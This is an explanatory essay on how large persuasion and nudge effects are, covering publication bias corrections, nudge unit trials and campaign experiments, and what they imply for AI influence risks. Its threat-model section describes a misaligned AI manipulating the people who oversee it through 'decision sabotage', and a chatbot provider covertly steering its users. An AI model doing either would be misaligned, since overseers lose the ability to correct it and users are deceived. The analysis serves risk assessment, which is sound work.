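# How large are the effects of persuasion and manipulation, and what do they mean for AI influence threats?

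## What the threat models assume and how influence is measured

Persuasion is the attempt to change what people believe, want or do by communicating with them. Psychologists, political scientists and advertisers have measured its effects since the first half of the twentieth century, and researchers have recently run the same kinds of experiments on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The results matter for AI safety because many accounts of how AI could do serious harm include a step where an AI system or its user changes the minds of many people, or of a few people in important positions. Some writers treat that step as easy, and others as close to impossible.

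Manipulation is the narrower term, meaning influence that works by deceiving people, exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their judgement, rather than by giving them reasons. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, written for the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, King (2026) illustrates the difference with two cases. One model gives a person facts for a sound decision about their health, and another uses fear to press them into a bad one. Google's risk modelling builds on a 2024 paper by El-Sayed and colleagues, which separates process harms (damage to a person's ability to decide for themselves) from outcome harms (such as lost money, illness or a degraded democracy). Most experiments measure how far opinions moved rather than either kind of harm, so a chatbot that persuades someone with accurate statistics can get the same score as one that makes the statistics up.

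### Four threats

The most familiar threat is a political campaign or foreign state using AI to persuade voters. How serious it is depends on how many votes the AI changes on election day compared with the margin of victory, so a one-point shift can change the result only in a close race. The effect also has to be compared with what the same money would have achieved through television ads and canvassers. The other side can usually buy the same AI tools.

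A chatbot provider that quietly steers its own users, by contrast, does not have to seek them out. Many use the chatbot daily, and no opponent can reply during the conversation. A very small push per user could matter if it is always in the same direction, so the threat depends on the average effect of repeated exposure and on how long the steering goes unnoticed. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a preprint that is otherwise doubtful about AI persuasion, describes a state version of this threat, in which governments that control AI development may embed their preferred narratives in the technology.

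Average effects are a poor guide to the threat from an AI that manipulates individuals. If a chatbot talks one user in a thousand into emptying a savings account and has no effect on the rest, the average effect is close to zero, but that user is still harmed. The relevant measure is how much long contact with the AI changes the behavior of the most susceptible people.

The last threat is that a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, influences the people who oversee it. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists "decision sabotage", along with sabotage of code and research, among the ways such a model could cause severe harm. The overseers are few, expert and to some degree forewarned, but their job includes listening to the model, which may know more than they do about the matter at hand. The threat depends on how likely the model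 is to change one particular decision, such as whether to deploy a system or dismiss a warning, and it may get many attempts.

### From reach to action

In all four cases, a message has to reach a person and change their mind, the change has to last, and the person has to act on it. The success rates at each step multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that a message reaches 30% of its intended audience and changes the minds of 5% of the people it reaches. If half of those changes last until the day that matters, and half of the people still changed by then act, the result is fewer than four acts per thousand people targeted. An experiment that pays people to read the message and questions them straight afterwards would measure only the 5%.

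The weakest step in the chain depends on the threat. For a campaign, reaching people is expensive. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on two survey experiments that put the cost of persuasion by chatbot at $48 to $75 per voter, against $100 for traditional methods, but found that traditional methods still scale better. A chatbot provider already has an audience, as does an AI that advises its overseers. The advising AI also hardly needs the last two steps, because an overseer who accepts bad advice can sign an approval within the hour. Evidence that persuasion fades within a month is therefore reassuring about elections but matters little for oversight.

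### The alarmed view and the sceptical view

The best-known statement of the alarmed view comes from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. In October 2023 he wrote on X that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general ...", and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". He did not give a mechanism or an effect size for this forecast.

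Researchers who worry have been more specific, and they worry mostly about volume. In *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business, the sociologist Robb Willer conceded that the effects he found in his studies would not alone "destabilize society". But AI-written messages had also reinforced people's existing beliefs, and Willer thought that foreign or domestic actors might flood social media during the 2026 US midterm elections to divide Americans further. "It would not be technically difficult to massively scale up AI-generated content," he said. Lukasz Olejnik (2026) argues in *Weaponising AI* that campaigns no longer need psychological profiles or highly personal messages. He says they can shape attitudes by generating plausible, authoritative-sounding information in bulk, and that AI-driven persuasion is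 "already affecting electoral politics".

Sceptics argue that audiences are hard to persuade. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argued that people are far less gullible than most of us suppose. They check what they hear against what they already believe and who is telling them, which Mercier calls "open vigilance". In his view, this is why most attempts at mass persuasion fail, including much wartime propaganda. Simon and Altay apply similar reasoning to generative AI and the 2024 elections in *Don't Panic Yet* (2025). They conclude that its impact "has been overblown" because mass persuasion is hard, target audiences are difficult to reach, and tailoring messages with AI adds little. They also argue that social and economic circumstances, culture and personal history affect how people vote more than anything an AI writes, and they see the alarm as part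 of a long "cycle of technology panics". *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* argues that the fears "are likely to outstrip reality" because most people will continue to see little political news, with or without AI, and lasting shifts in mass opinion will remain hard to achieve.

These positions contradict each other less than their tone suggests. Willer and Olejnik focus on the supply of messages, which AI has plainly made cheap to produce, while the sceptics focus on attention, durability and votes. If both are right, there would be much more propaganda but little change in election results. A commentary in *Science*, *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, took a middle position after two sets of experiments with chatbots, calling AI effectively "although not extraordinarily" persuasive.

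Two important questions remain. The first is whether the limits on persuasion lie in the audience or in the persuader. If people resist because they are not paying attention or made up their minds long ago, a more capable model would be little more persuasive. If they resist because nobody has yet put a good, patient, well-informed case to them, it could be much more persuasive, and evidence from 2024 is of little use for judging Altman's forecast. The second is how far the sceptical argument applies beyond mass politics. Its best points are that people are hard to reach and that they hear from both sides, and these do not hold for a provider's daily users, a lonely person in a months-long conversation with a chatbot, or an engineer reading a model's report on its own safety.

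### How companies and the EU treat the risk

The developers of the most capable models publish frameworks that state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. These frameworks have not treated persuasion consistently.

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (December 2023) tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. It graded each from "low" to "critical", and critical persuasion meant a model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their natural interest. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) set out five criteria for the risks the company would track: plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and "instantaneous or irremediable". The last two look hardest for persuasion to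 meet, since propaganda is old and opinion usually shifts slowly enough for people to respond. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its Model Spec (which sets out how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

Opinion on the change was split. Fortune (2025) reported criticism from the computer scientist Oren Etzioni and an unnamed safety researcher's view that the change was reasonable. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that "key risk areas are being downgraded and excluded".

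In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the risks for which it sets a Critical Capability Level, a threshold at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes countermeasures. Under the current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 from April, a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in conversations with people in high-stakes settings that Google has identified. The change must also reasonably result in additional expected harm at a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. The framework sets no effect size for "substantially", and Google still marks the whole threshold as exploratory.

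Google reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro manipulated people more effectively than material made without generative AI, but not significantly more effectively than earlier models. Google also reported that the model stayed below the alert thresholds, which are meant to give warning before a model reaches the critical level. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, has a chapter on harmful manipulation that includes threat models and independent external testing. xAI also tests for harmful manipulation, and includes it with cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction in the assessment of dual-use capabilities in its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026).

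OpenAI then returned to the subject because of the European Union. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, treats harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. (Article 5 of the Act separately bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.) METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote a template for companies based on the code, with harmful manipulation as one of its four main risks. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the EU code and a Californian law. It covers harmful manipulation and gives influence operations and election interference as examples.

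OpenAI describes three tiers of rising capability for cyber offence, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control, but none for manipulation. The company says it is in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation risk, and that monitoring after release may be more suitable than testing beforehand. The document's general yardstick for severe harm is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, and a swayed election has no obvious place on that scale. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of OpenAI's approach, and its tracked categories still exclude persuasion.

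These frameworks do not fully cover the four threats. Google classifies manipulation as misuse, which it defines as harm done by threat actors with deployed or stolen models. This definition includes hostile campaigns and fraud but not a provider that decides to steer its own users, and Google considers that background checks and access restrictions already deal with misuse by insiders. A misaligned model's influence on its overseers comes under a separate heading, where the tests measure stealth and situational awareness but have no threshold for how persuasive the model is. Google also justifies its fairly modest security recommendation for manipulative models by the "lower velocity of harm" and society's ability to defend itself. OpenAI's "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion likewise assumes that the harm is slow enough for society to respond, which is reasonable for public opinion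 but doubtful for a single decision in a laboratory.

### Effect sizes, experiments and averages

Researchers report influence in two main units. A percentage-point effect (pp) is the difference between a treated and an untreated group, either on a scale from 0 to 100 or in the share of people who do something. A standard deviation effect (SD, also called Cohen's d) is the difference divided by the spread of the outcome, which lets researchers compare studies that used different scales.

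Suppose people who talk to a chatbot about a policy average 55 on a 100-point agreement scale, and people who do not talk to it average 50. The effect is 5 pp. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the effect is also 5 ÷ 25 = 0.2 SD, which puts the average treated person at about the 58th percentile of the untreated group. If the 5 pp were instead a rise in voter turnout from 50% to 55%, it would be only 0.1 SD, because a yes-or-no outcome near 50% has a standard deviation of 50 points.

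The two uses of "percentage point" are easy to confuse. A five-point average shift on a scale does not mean that five people in a hundred changed sides, because everyone may have moved five points, or one person in ten may have moved fifty. If opinions follow a bell curve centred on 50, the shift in the example moves about 8% of people across the midpoint. It moves far fewer across if most people are near the two ends of the scale.

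Nearly all the evidence on AI persuasion comes from survey experiments, in which researchers recruit or pay people to take in a message or have a conversation, and then question them. *Researchers find what makes AI chatbots politically persuasive* describes a typical design. Participants rated their agreement with a political stance before and after talking to an AI. A control group discussed the same issue with the same models, but the researchers did not ask the models to persuade them. This accounts for the drift in people's answers when they think about an issue for ten minutes, whoever they are talking to. The design cleanly isolates the second link of the chain, being moved. It fixes the first link at 100%, since participants are paid to pay attention, and usually provides little evidence about the last. King gives the same warning about Google DeepMind's own experiments, which took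 place in a controlled setting and "do not necessarily predict real-world behaviors".

A field experiment randomises people in the setting where the influence would ordinarily reach them. For example, a campaign might mail half the households on a list and then look up who voted. This tests more of the chain at once but requires large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 1 percentage point difference in an outcome that occurs about half the time, a simple comparison needs about 39,000 people in each group.

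Field experiments also produce two valid averages. In one hypothetical campaign, 10,000 people are assigned to a visit from a canvasser and another 10,000 are left alone. A quarter of the first group answer the door. Support for the candidate is then 51% among everyone assigned to a visit and 50% among the rest. The intention-to-treat effect, the average for everyone assigned, is 1 pp. The effect on those reached is 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4 pp, provided that the visits did nothing to people who never opened the door. A campaign manager deciding whether to pay for the canvass needs the first figure, while someone studying how persuasive a doorstep conversation is needs the second. Survey experiments give something close to the second figure because nearly everybody in them gets the message, so anyone who multiplies it by the whole electorate is assuming that the message reaches every voter.

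### Publication bias

Even a well-measured effect can mislead if studies that found smaller effects were never published. Publication bias is the tendency for significant or striking results to be published more often than others. It distorts the evidence most when both the true effects and the studies are small, as was long usual in research on influence.

Suppose a technique shifts opinion by 0.1 SD, and many teams test it with 50 people in each group. The standard error of each estimate, the amount by which chance typically throws it off, is the square root of 2/50, or 0.2 SD. By the usual convention, a result is significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here is 0.39 SD. That is about four times the true effect, so no team can get an estimate that is both accurate and significant. Around 7% of the teams will, by chance, find a significant effect in the right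 direction, and their estimates will average about 0.48 SD. Slightly under 1% will find a significant effect in the wrong direction.

If journals print only the significant positive results, a reader finds a consistent literature that puts the effect at nearly five times its true size. On the 100-point scale above, a shift of 2.5 points has become one of 12. Averaging the published studies does not help, because they all err in the same direction. Larger samples do:

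| People per group | Smallest positive result that is significant | Share of studies that find one | Average of those results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.39 SD | 7% | 0.48 SD |
| 200 | 0.20 SD | 17% | 0.25 SD |
| 1,000 | 0.09 SD | 61% | 0.13 SD |
| 5,000 | 0.04 SD | over 99% | 0.10 SD |

*True effect 0.1 SD in every row.*

The exaggeration arises even though every team in the example ran an honest experiment and reported it correctly. Statisticians can estimate how many results are missing and adjust the average, but the adjusted figure depends on assumptions about the unpublished results. A large experiment needs much less adjustment if the researchers committed to publishing whatever they found. Several recent studies of AI persuasion are large enough to belong in the bottom half of the table.

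## Nudges and the correction for publication bias

A nudge is a change in how a choice is set up that makes people more likely to pick one option, without banning the others or making them much more expensive. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the idea in their book *Nudge* (2008). For example, an energy company can tell households how much electricity their neighbours use, a city can rewrite a confusing letter about an unpaid fine, and an employer can enrol new staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. Governments took up the idea quickly, and more than 200 teams around the world now apply it.

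Many nudges offer no argument, so they are not persuasion in the strict sense. They are still a good first case because researchers have tested them hundreds of times, mostly by measuring what people do rather than what they think, and the average published effect was much smaller after other researchers corrected for publication bias.

### The dispute over 0.43

Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled studies with over two million participants. They first reported an average effect of 0.45 SD, then revised it to 0.43 SD after a correction to the data, based on 447 effects in 212 publications. An effect of that size would put the average nudged person at about the 67th percentile of people who were not nudged. Changes to the structure of a choice, such as a new default, had larger effects than information or reminders, and nudges about food had the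 largest effects. Mertens and colleagues concluded that nudging was "an effective and widely applicable behavior change tool".

The smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, which is a sign of publication bias. They recalculated the average under two assumed levels of bias. Moderate bias would reduce it to 0.31 SD and severe bias to 0.08 SD. They thought the data only partly supported the severe scenario, and kept the uncorrected figure as their headline result.

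In July 2022 *PNAS*, which had published the paper, printed three letters reanalysing its data. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three corrections for publication bias, each of which brought the average close to zero. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, used a newer method and estimated the average at 0.04 SD. Bakdash and Marusich (2022), in *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means*, examined how the effects were distributed. In most areas the reported effects cut off sharply at or just below zero, as would happen if researchers had withheld unfavourable results, and a few effects were very large. About 63% of all the effects were smaller than the average, so the average overstated the typical effect.

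| Treatment of the same data | Average effect (SD) |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.43 |
| Moderate bias assumed | 0.31 |
| Severe bias assumed | 0.08 |
| Trim-and-fill | 0.08 |
| Only studies with adequate statistical power | 0.07 |
| Selection model | −0.01 |
| Robust Bayesian meta-analysis | 0.04 |
| The same, with only the most precise estimate from each study | 0.11 |

In their reply, according to *How effective is nudging? #3*, the original authors accepted that publication bias was an issue.

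### How the corrections work

In trim-and-fill, the analyst plots each study's effect against its precision. Without publication bias, the points should form a symmetrical funnel, narrow among the large studies and wide among the small ones. If small studies with unfavourable results are missing, the funnel is lopsided. The analyst then trims the extreme favourable results that have no counterpart on the other side and recalculates the centre from the rest. Finally, the analyst puts the trimmed results back and adds a mirror image of each on the empty side.

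Trim-and-fill restores the funnel's symmetry, but selective publication does not always make the funnel asymmetric. In the earlier example, with a true effect of 0.1 SD and 50 people per group, journals print only estimates above 0.39 SD. Trimming moves the centre to the average of the remaining published results, which must also be above 0.39 SD, and the method then adds mirror images around that centre. The "corrected" average therefore stays above 0.39 SD, about four times the true effect. Trim-and-fill did better on the nudge data, probably because those data include many small and non-significant effects.

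A selection model starts from the publication process. In its simplest form it has five steps:

1. The analyst assumes that the true effects of different nudges follow a bell curve with an unknown mean μ and an unknown spread τ.
2. Each study's estimate is its own true effect plus chance error, and the study's standard error s gives the typical size of that error. Before any selection, estimates from such a study follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance τ² + s².
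3. The analyst adds a publication rule. For example, significant results always appear and the rest appear with an unknown probability γ.
4. Multiplying the curve by the rule, and rescaling so that the total is 1, gives the distribution of *published* results that any particular μ, τ and γ would produce.
5. A computer searches for the values of μ, τ and γ that make the actual published results most likely. The value of μ is the corrected average, covering the unpublished studies as well.

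In symbols, if w(x) is the probability that a study with result x appears, and N is the bell curve from the second step, the density of published results is

w(x) · N(x; μ, τ² + s²) ÷ ∫ w(u) · N(u; μ, τ² + s²) du.

The clearest evidence about γ is a jump in the number of published results at the significance threshold. Chance alone should produce about as many results just below the threshold as just above it, so a shortage on one side suggests that studies are missing. Suppose a literature has 90 significant results averaging 0.5 SD and 10 non-significant ones averaging 0.1 SD, for an overall average of 0.46 SD. If non-significant results had only a one-in-ten chance of being published, those 10 would represent 100 studies, and the average over all 190 studies would be 0.29 SD.

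Maier and colleagues used robust Bayesian meta-analysis, which averages the results of many models rather than relying on a single account of publication bias. These include several selection models, as well as regressions of effect size on standard error that estimate the effect at a standard error of zero, which corresponds to a study of unlimited size. The models differ in whether they assume a real average effect, publication bias, and variation between studies. Models that predicted the data better get more weight in the average.

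It also produces a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit an average effect of exactly zero with how well they fit a nonzero one. For nudges overall the ratio was 0.95, so the data barely favoured either. With only the most precise estimate from each study, they favoured a nonzero average by about three to one. The evidence was clearer for two kinds of nudge, favouring a zero average by 34 to 1 for information and by 9 to 1 for assistance such as reminders. For changes to the structure of a choice it was inconclusive, with an estimate of 0.12 SD and an interval from 0 to 0.43. "No evidence for nudging" was therefore a fair title for the overall result only if it meant that the question was still open.

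### Is there such a thing as the average nudge?

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, a post on their blog Data Colada, objected to both the original average and the corrected ones. They looked up the studies with the largest and smallest effects in two categories. Among reminders, the smallest effect (−0.12 SD) came from labelling a vegetarian meal "dish of the day" in Denmark. With the label, 4 of 37 students chose the meal, compared with 7 of 47 without it. The largest effect (1.18 SD) came from a study of 46 teenagers, some of whom got text messages reminding them to go to bed on time. That experiment found no effect overall, but the meta-analysis included only the significant result for the 20 white participants, because the meta-analysts had asked for the other teenagers' figures and received no reply.

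The largest effect among the food studies, 3.08 SD, came from a study in which a cafeteria served some customers 50% more pasta and they ate more. Barbara Rolls, who ran the study, told the bloggers that "there was no nudging involved". Simmons and colleagues argued that nobody planning a nudge should care about an average of such studies, corrected or not. They also doubted the corrections. Maier and colleagues had estimated that nudges about money have an average effect of zero, with no sign that the effect varies. That would mean that choosing people's car insurance for them by default has the same effect as reminding them of a promise to repay a loan. Researchers may also not bother to test nudges that obviously work, which would bias the average downward.

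Maier and colleagues replied in a *Rejoinder* on the blog Bayesian Spectacles. They agreed that the nudges were very different, and said that with hindsight they would have put "No Overall Evidence" in their title. But they defended the average as a guard against taking single results at face value. For example, one result from 20 participants put the effect of bedtime texts on white teenagers at 1.18 SD. Few people would accept that estimate on so little data, and combining it with the results for other reminders gives about 0.07 SD. After correcting for publication bias, they still found that true effects varied considerably, with a standard deviation of 0.32, and that about 21.5% of nudges had an effect above 0.3 SD.

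If true effects follow a bell curve with the same average of 0.04 and standard deviation of 0.32, about 45% of them are below zero, and about one nudge in seven has an effect below −0.3 SD. *What is the Effect of Nudging?*, a 2026 reassessment on the blog Replication Index, starts from this implication. In the published data, 91% of the estimates are positive. The correction methods explain the shortage of negative results by assuming that researchers found them but did not publish them. But the true effects might not follow a bell curve. The published results would look much the same if most nudges did almost nothing, a few did a lot and hardly any backfired. The data alone are not enough to tell which account is right.

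Replication Index therefore calculated the average for the positive effects only. It was 0.26 SD under the robust Bayesian model, 0.44 under the selection model, and 0.37 (interval 0.14 to 0.60) under a method that does not assume a bell curve.

The positive-only averages are less useful than they look. The positive half of any bell curve centred on zero averages about 0.8 standard deviations of the full curve, so if effects vary widely, this figure will be sizeable even when nudges achieve nothing on balance. The positive-only averages would help a planner who could tell in advance which nudges will work, but Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) concluded in a later review, *Generalizability of Choice Architecture Interventions*, that researchers and practitioners cannot reliably do so.

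### A record with nothing missing

All of these methods rely on guesses about the unpublished studies. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) avoids this by using trials from two of the largest nudge units in the United States, which had kept a report on every trial they ran, whatever the result. One unit worked with federal agencies and the other mostly with cities. The analysis includes the 126 randomised trials that had a proper control group, a yes-or-no outcome and no financial incentive. These covered 23 million people and 241 nudges, mostly letters, postcards and emails. The paper compares these trials with 26 published academic trials, covering 74 nudges, that met the same conditions.

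The academic nudges raised the share of people who did the desired thing by an average of 8.7 pp, from a base of 26.0%. The nudge units' nudges raised it by an average of 1.4 pp, from a base of 17.3%. The median effects, 4.1 pp and 0.5 pp, were further apart in relative terms.

The typical academic nudge trial had 484 people in its treatment group, enough to reliably detect an effect of about 6 pp. The typical nudge unit trial had about 10,000, enough to detect 0.8 pp. The most significant result was just past the significance threshold in nine academic papers and just short of it in only two. DellaVigna and Linos fitted a selection model and estimated that trials with no significant result were a tenth as likely to be published as the others. Correcting for this reduced the academic average from 8.7 pp to 3.9 pp. Publication bias explained about 70% of the gap between the two sets of trials,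 though with a wide margin of error.

Most of the rest came from differences in the nudges. For example, over a quarter of the academic nudges involved meeting people in person, while almost none of the units' did. DellaVigna and Linos also simulated studying the nudge units' true effects with the academics' small samples and selective publication. The average effect rose from 1.4 pp to about 3.4 pp. With small samples but no selective publication, it did not change.

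Academic researchers had not expected this. When DellaVigna and Linos described the project and asked for forecasts, the median academic predicted an effect of 4.0 pp for the nudge units, while the median practitioner predicted 1.95 pp.

In the nudge units' complete record, a single bell curve fitted the results badly, and a mixture of two fitted much better. About 78% of trials came from a group centred on 0.35 pp, and the rest from a group centred on 5.1 pp. Replication Index was therefore right to suspect a lopsided distribution, with many tiny effects and a minority of useful ones. The critics were also right that the published average was far too high.

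For most purposes, 1.4 pp is the number to use. It is an intention-to-treat effect on what people did, so it already accounts for unopened letters. Its size in standard deviations depends on how it is converted. At the average base rate it is about 0.04 SD. Averaging each trial's effect on the odds, as is common when pooling yes-or-no outcomes, gives about 0.15 SD, because some trials raised a rare behaviour by a large proportion. Both figures are well below 0.43. DellaVigna and Linos consider 1.4 pp a lower bound on what behavioural science can do, since the units worked under tight constraints and an agency can adopt the best nudge in a trial rather than the average one.

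Research on climate behaviour shows a similar pattern. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 144 estimates from 91 field studies of efforts to get people to save energy, recycle or drive less without paying them. Before correction, the average effect was a 0.093 SD reduction in the harmful behaviour. Correcting for publication bias with robust Bayesian meta-analysis brought the average to zero, with odds of more than 60 to 1 in favour of no average effect.

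That result depends heavily on a regression that received almost all the weight. It treats any tendency for small studies to find larger effects as bias, although small studies may also use more intensive methods. With selection models alone, the estimate was 0.064 SD and the evidence was inconclusive. The 11 estimates for nudges proper still averaged 0.17 SD after the full correction, but the evidence was again inconclusive. In a simpler comparison that needs no model, studies with fewer than 100 people per group found an average effect of 0.34 SD, those with 100 to 500 found 0.14 SD, and those with more than 500 found 0.03 SD. Hardaker and colleagues point out that reliably detecting an effect of 0.03 SD takes about 40,000 people, and that fewer than half of the estimates from the largest studies had that many.

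### Defaults

Szaszi and colleagues saw no reason to expect large and consistent effects, but they named defaults as an exception. A default decides what happens to people who do nothing. In the first version of their paper, Mertens and colleagues put the average effect of defaults at 0.62 SD, before any correction. They also described a well-known comparison of European countries. In countries that register everyone as an organ donor unless they object, the registration rate was nearly 60 pp higher than in countries where people have to sign up. The countries differ in other ways too, and being registered by default shows only that a person did not object. Still, no letter or reminder has an effect close to that size.

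The nudge units rarely got to change a default, and DellaVigna and Linos left out the one trial that did. But when the units redesigned the choice, for instance by making people actively pick an option, take-up rose by 7.0 percentage points, five times the average across all their trials.

Researchers have tracked the effects of defaults for longest in retirement saving. Automatic enrolment greatly increases the share of employees who pay into a pension plan. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) examines how much more those employees end up saving, using data from nine US firms that had introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. The policies applied only to people who joined after a certain date, so the researchers could compare about 62,000 employees who joined in the year after that date with about 56,000 who joined in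 the year before.

Calculated as in the early studies, from first-year contributions and an assumption that 85% of people accept the automatic increases, the policies raised saving by 2.6% of income. Once Choi and colleagues had followed people's actual behaviour for longer, the figure was 0.6%, a fall of 77%. Publication bias had nothing to do with it:

- Employees who joined before the policies raised their own contributions over time and caught up with much of the difference.
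- Only 40% of those still at the firms with automatic increases accepted the first one, and fewer accepted each later one.
- Many people left before they had a right to keep all of their employer's contributions.
- People who left took out 42% of their balances in cash.

Nine firms are a small sample, and acceptance of automatic increases is higher elsewhere, at about 60% in plans run by the investment company Vanguard. Using Vanguard's rates raised the estimates for firms with automatic increases, but only by about 0.4% of income. Choi and colleagues did not dispute that defaults change what people do at first. The early estimates were wrong because the first-year effect did not last. Employees had many later chances to undo the default, and they started again when they changed jobs.

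### What a threat model can use

The nudge units' record is a reasonable starting point for estimating the effect of an AI system that sends a standard message to a large population. Such a message might change the behaviour of about one person in a hundred. Among ten million people, an effect of 1.4 pp is 140,000 people, which could matter in a close contest but would otherwise be hard to notice. A published estimate several times larger should carry little weight by itself if it comes from small studies and hasn't been corrected for publication bias.

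The variation matters as much as the average, because some actors can exploit it. A foreign propagandist who cannot see how people respond can expect roughly the average result, but a chatbot provider with millions of users can test hundreds of variants on groups of 10,000 and keep the few that work. For the provider, the group of trials centred on 5 percentage points is a better guide to the effects it could achieve than the overall average, even though nobody could have predicted which nudges would fall in that group.

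Defaults are especially relevant to AI assistants that book, buy or fill in forms for their users, since an assistant's first suggestion works much like a default. The pension evidence implies that the effect will shrink where people have time and reason to revisit the choice, but an overseer who approves a model's recommended setting may never revisit it.

Nearly all of these nudges were fixed messages or designs that could not be adapted to a person's objections, so their small average effect is not an upper limit on what a persuader could achieve in a long conversation with one person.

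## Election campaigns and political advertising

Election campaigns spend heavily on persuasion, and almost half of a typical US congressional campaign's budget goes to television ads. Most of the voters that campaigns target are loyal to a party and also hear from the other side, and both would still be true if a campaign used AI. The best evidence comes from the United States, where researchers have run field experiments during real campaigns and survey experiments in which people watch an ad and then say how they would vote.

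### Mail, phone calls and canvassing

Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, collected every public study they could find that credibly measured how campaign contact affects Americans' choice of candidate. They combined 40 field experiments on mail, phone calls, canvassing and ads with nine new studies of their own. Where possible, they used the effect on people the campaign reached, so that unanswered doors would not lower the estimate for canvassing.

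In the earlier studies, contacting voters in the last two months of a general election had an average effect of about zero. Kalla and Broockman's best guess from these studies was that a campaign persuades about one voter in 800, and their most optimistic estimate was one in 175. Missing studies are unlikely to hide a larger effect, since the researchers heard of at least five more experiments that found nothing and were never written up. Experiments that randomised whole precincts, and so did not rely on survey answers, had an average effect of −0.02 percentage points.

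The evidence on face-to-face and phone contact was thin, so Kalla and Broockman worked with Working America, a national door-to-door canvassing organisation. It first recruited voters by mail for online surveys on many topics, so that they would not connect the surveys with the later visit. Canvassers then went to their homes and gave the recruited voters who answered the door either a political message or a placebo message. Only these voters, in both groups, received the follow-up survey. For the political message, canvassers asked voters which issue mattered most to them and then described the candidates' records on it, so the message was already partly tailored to the listener.

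The experiments measured within two months of the 2016 election had an average effect of −0.005 SD. When Kalla and Broockman combined their new studies with earlier ones, the average effect was 0.58 percentage points for personal contact (interval −0.50 to 1.66) and 0.28 points for mail, leaflets, TV and online ads (interval −0.27 to 0.83). A campaign can therefore reasonably expect an effect of about zero, but the data do not rule out an effect of about one point, which could decide a close race if the campaign reached most voters.

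Working America's canvassers could persuade voters. In Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, they raised support for their candidate by about 11 percentage points, nearly three times the average for primaries. Campaign contact also changed votes on ballot measures, where people vote on a policy and the ballot lists no party names.

Contact well before a general election had an effect too, but it did not last. Four studies measured the same people twice, and three of them also tried the same kind of contact again near election day:

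| Contact and race | Early contact, measured immediately | Early contact, measured later | Late contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislature | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| TV ads, governor | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Canvassing, US Senate (Ohio) | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing, state legislature (special election) | 5.8 | 1.9 | not tested |

*Effects in percentage points, from Kalla and Broockman. Only the figures in the first column are statistically significant.*

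The effect of the TV ads disappeared within a week. The first survey in each study found an effect of three to six points, and most survey experiments stop after one survey, so they would miss this kind of decline.

Some campaigns also changed votes close to a general election by working unusually hard to find persuadable people. In one case, mail produced a gain of 3.9 pp, but the organisers had first surveyed voters individually to find the persuadable ones, and most voters do not answer such surveys. Working America ran trials early in the 2016 campaign to learn which groups responded, then sent its canvassers to those groups. In a brief for campaigners, Kalla and Broockman (2017) reported that in one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting based on polls and intuition. The evidence for this method is weaker than for the main result, because it compares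 changes over time between contacted and uncontacted people who were not randomly assigned to those groups. Only one of the four estimates of this kind for 2016 was significant.

### One ad at a time

A small average effect might hide large effects of some ads on some people. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested this by repeating an experiment through most of the 2016 presidential campaign. In each of 29 weeks, they showed a new national sample one or two current campaign ads, or a car insurance ad as a placebo, and then asked about the candidates. In total, they ran 59 experiments on 49 ads with 34,000 people.

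On average, an ad moved the candidate's favourability in the intended direction by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, or just over 1% of the scale's length. It moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, which was not significantly different from zero. Attack ads worked about as well as positive ones, and ads from outside groups about as well as those from the candidates. Effects were similar for Republicans, Democrats and independents, and for people in battleground states and elsewhere. The partial exception was that Democrats responded more to pro-Democratic ads than to pro-Republican ones, but Republicans did not show a matching pattern.

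Only four of the weekly favourability results were statistically significant, and three of those went in the wrong direction. *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* gives the largest positive result as 0.43 points, almost nine times the average. If publication bias had led journals to print only the four significant results, political scientists might now believe that ads backfire in May and October.

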